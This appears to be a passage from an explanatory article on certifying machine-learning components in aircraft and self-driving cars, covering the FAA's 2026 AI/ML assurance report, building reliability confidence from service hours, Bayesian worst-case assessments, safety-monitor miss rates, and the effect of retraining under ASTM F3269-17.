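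The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It assessed run-time assurance together with contingency management, which decides what the aircraft should do after something goes wrong. The report treats both as ways to reduce risk, but recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes and more research on real-time monitoring and human-AI interaction. It concludes that safe use in critical systems requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and it does not support the claim that adding a monitor is enough.

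### Hours in service

Aircraft in service eventually supply more hours than any test programme. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how a manufacturer could use those hours to build confidence in stages. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by then, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. On the first day, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet, not in all 62 million. If those months pass without a failure, the added experience supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

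The method still needs good evidence at the start. An assessor who initially considers every failure probability equally likely, and then sees 1,000 flights without a failure, should expect only an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which a regulator would need at each step. Passengers on the early flights also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Evidence about the rarest events takes years to gather even from all the world's traffic. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions of jets at about one in 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's traffic.

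Learned components are likely to fail sometimes during testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on self-driving cars, notes that conservative Bayesian methods had been developed for systems such as nuclear protection, where assessors expect no failures at all. It extends these methods to AI systems, which do fail in operation. Assessors can apply the extended methods only if the record shows what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If only 500 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed 0.4 per cent of the dangers. An assessor whose log recorded only "four errors" could not tell whether the monitor had missed none of the dangers or as many as 0.8 per cent. Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors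 who try to use such coarse records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

If a monitor stops a car and no accident follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the stop was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, using data from just before the stop and a model of the other road users. Similarly, if a pilot corrects bad landing guidance and lands safely, the guidance will appear to have worked unless the recorder kept both the guidance and the aircraft's true position.

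Hours flown in one set of conditions count for less in another. In a worked example for self-driving cars in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions raise confidence in a system from 80 to 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and more of these would add little. The example also assumes that the new conditions are probably no harder than the old, which an operator moving its aircraft from Florida to Norway could not assume.

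Retraining a network can change its answers anywhere in the ODD, so the old version's failure-free hours no longer apply directly to the new one. ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft with complex functions, is partly a response to this problem. According to Cofer, its developers wanted the FAA to accept the monitors and the architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. The monitor would keep its service record through each change, but its miss rate would need to be measured again, because the retrained network may make mistakes that the monitor has not encountered before.
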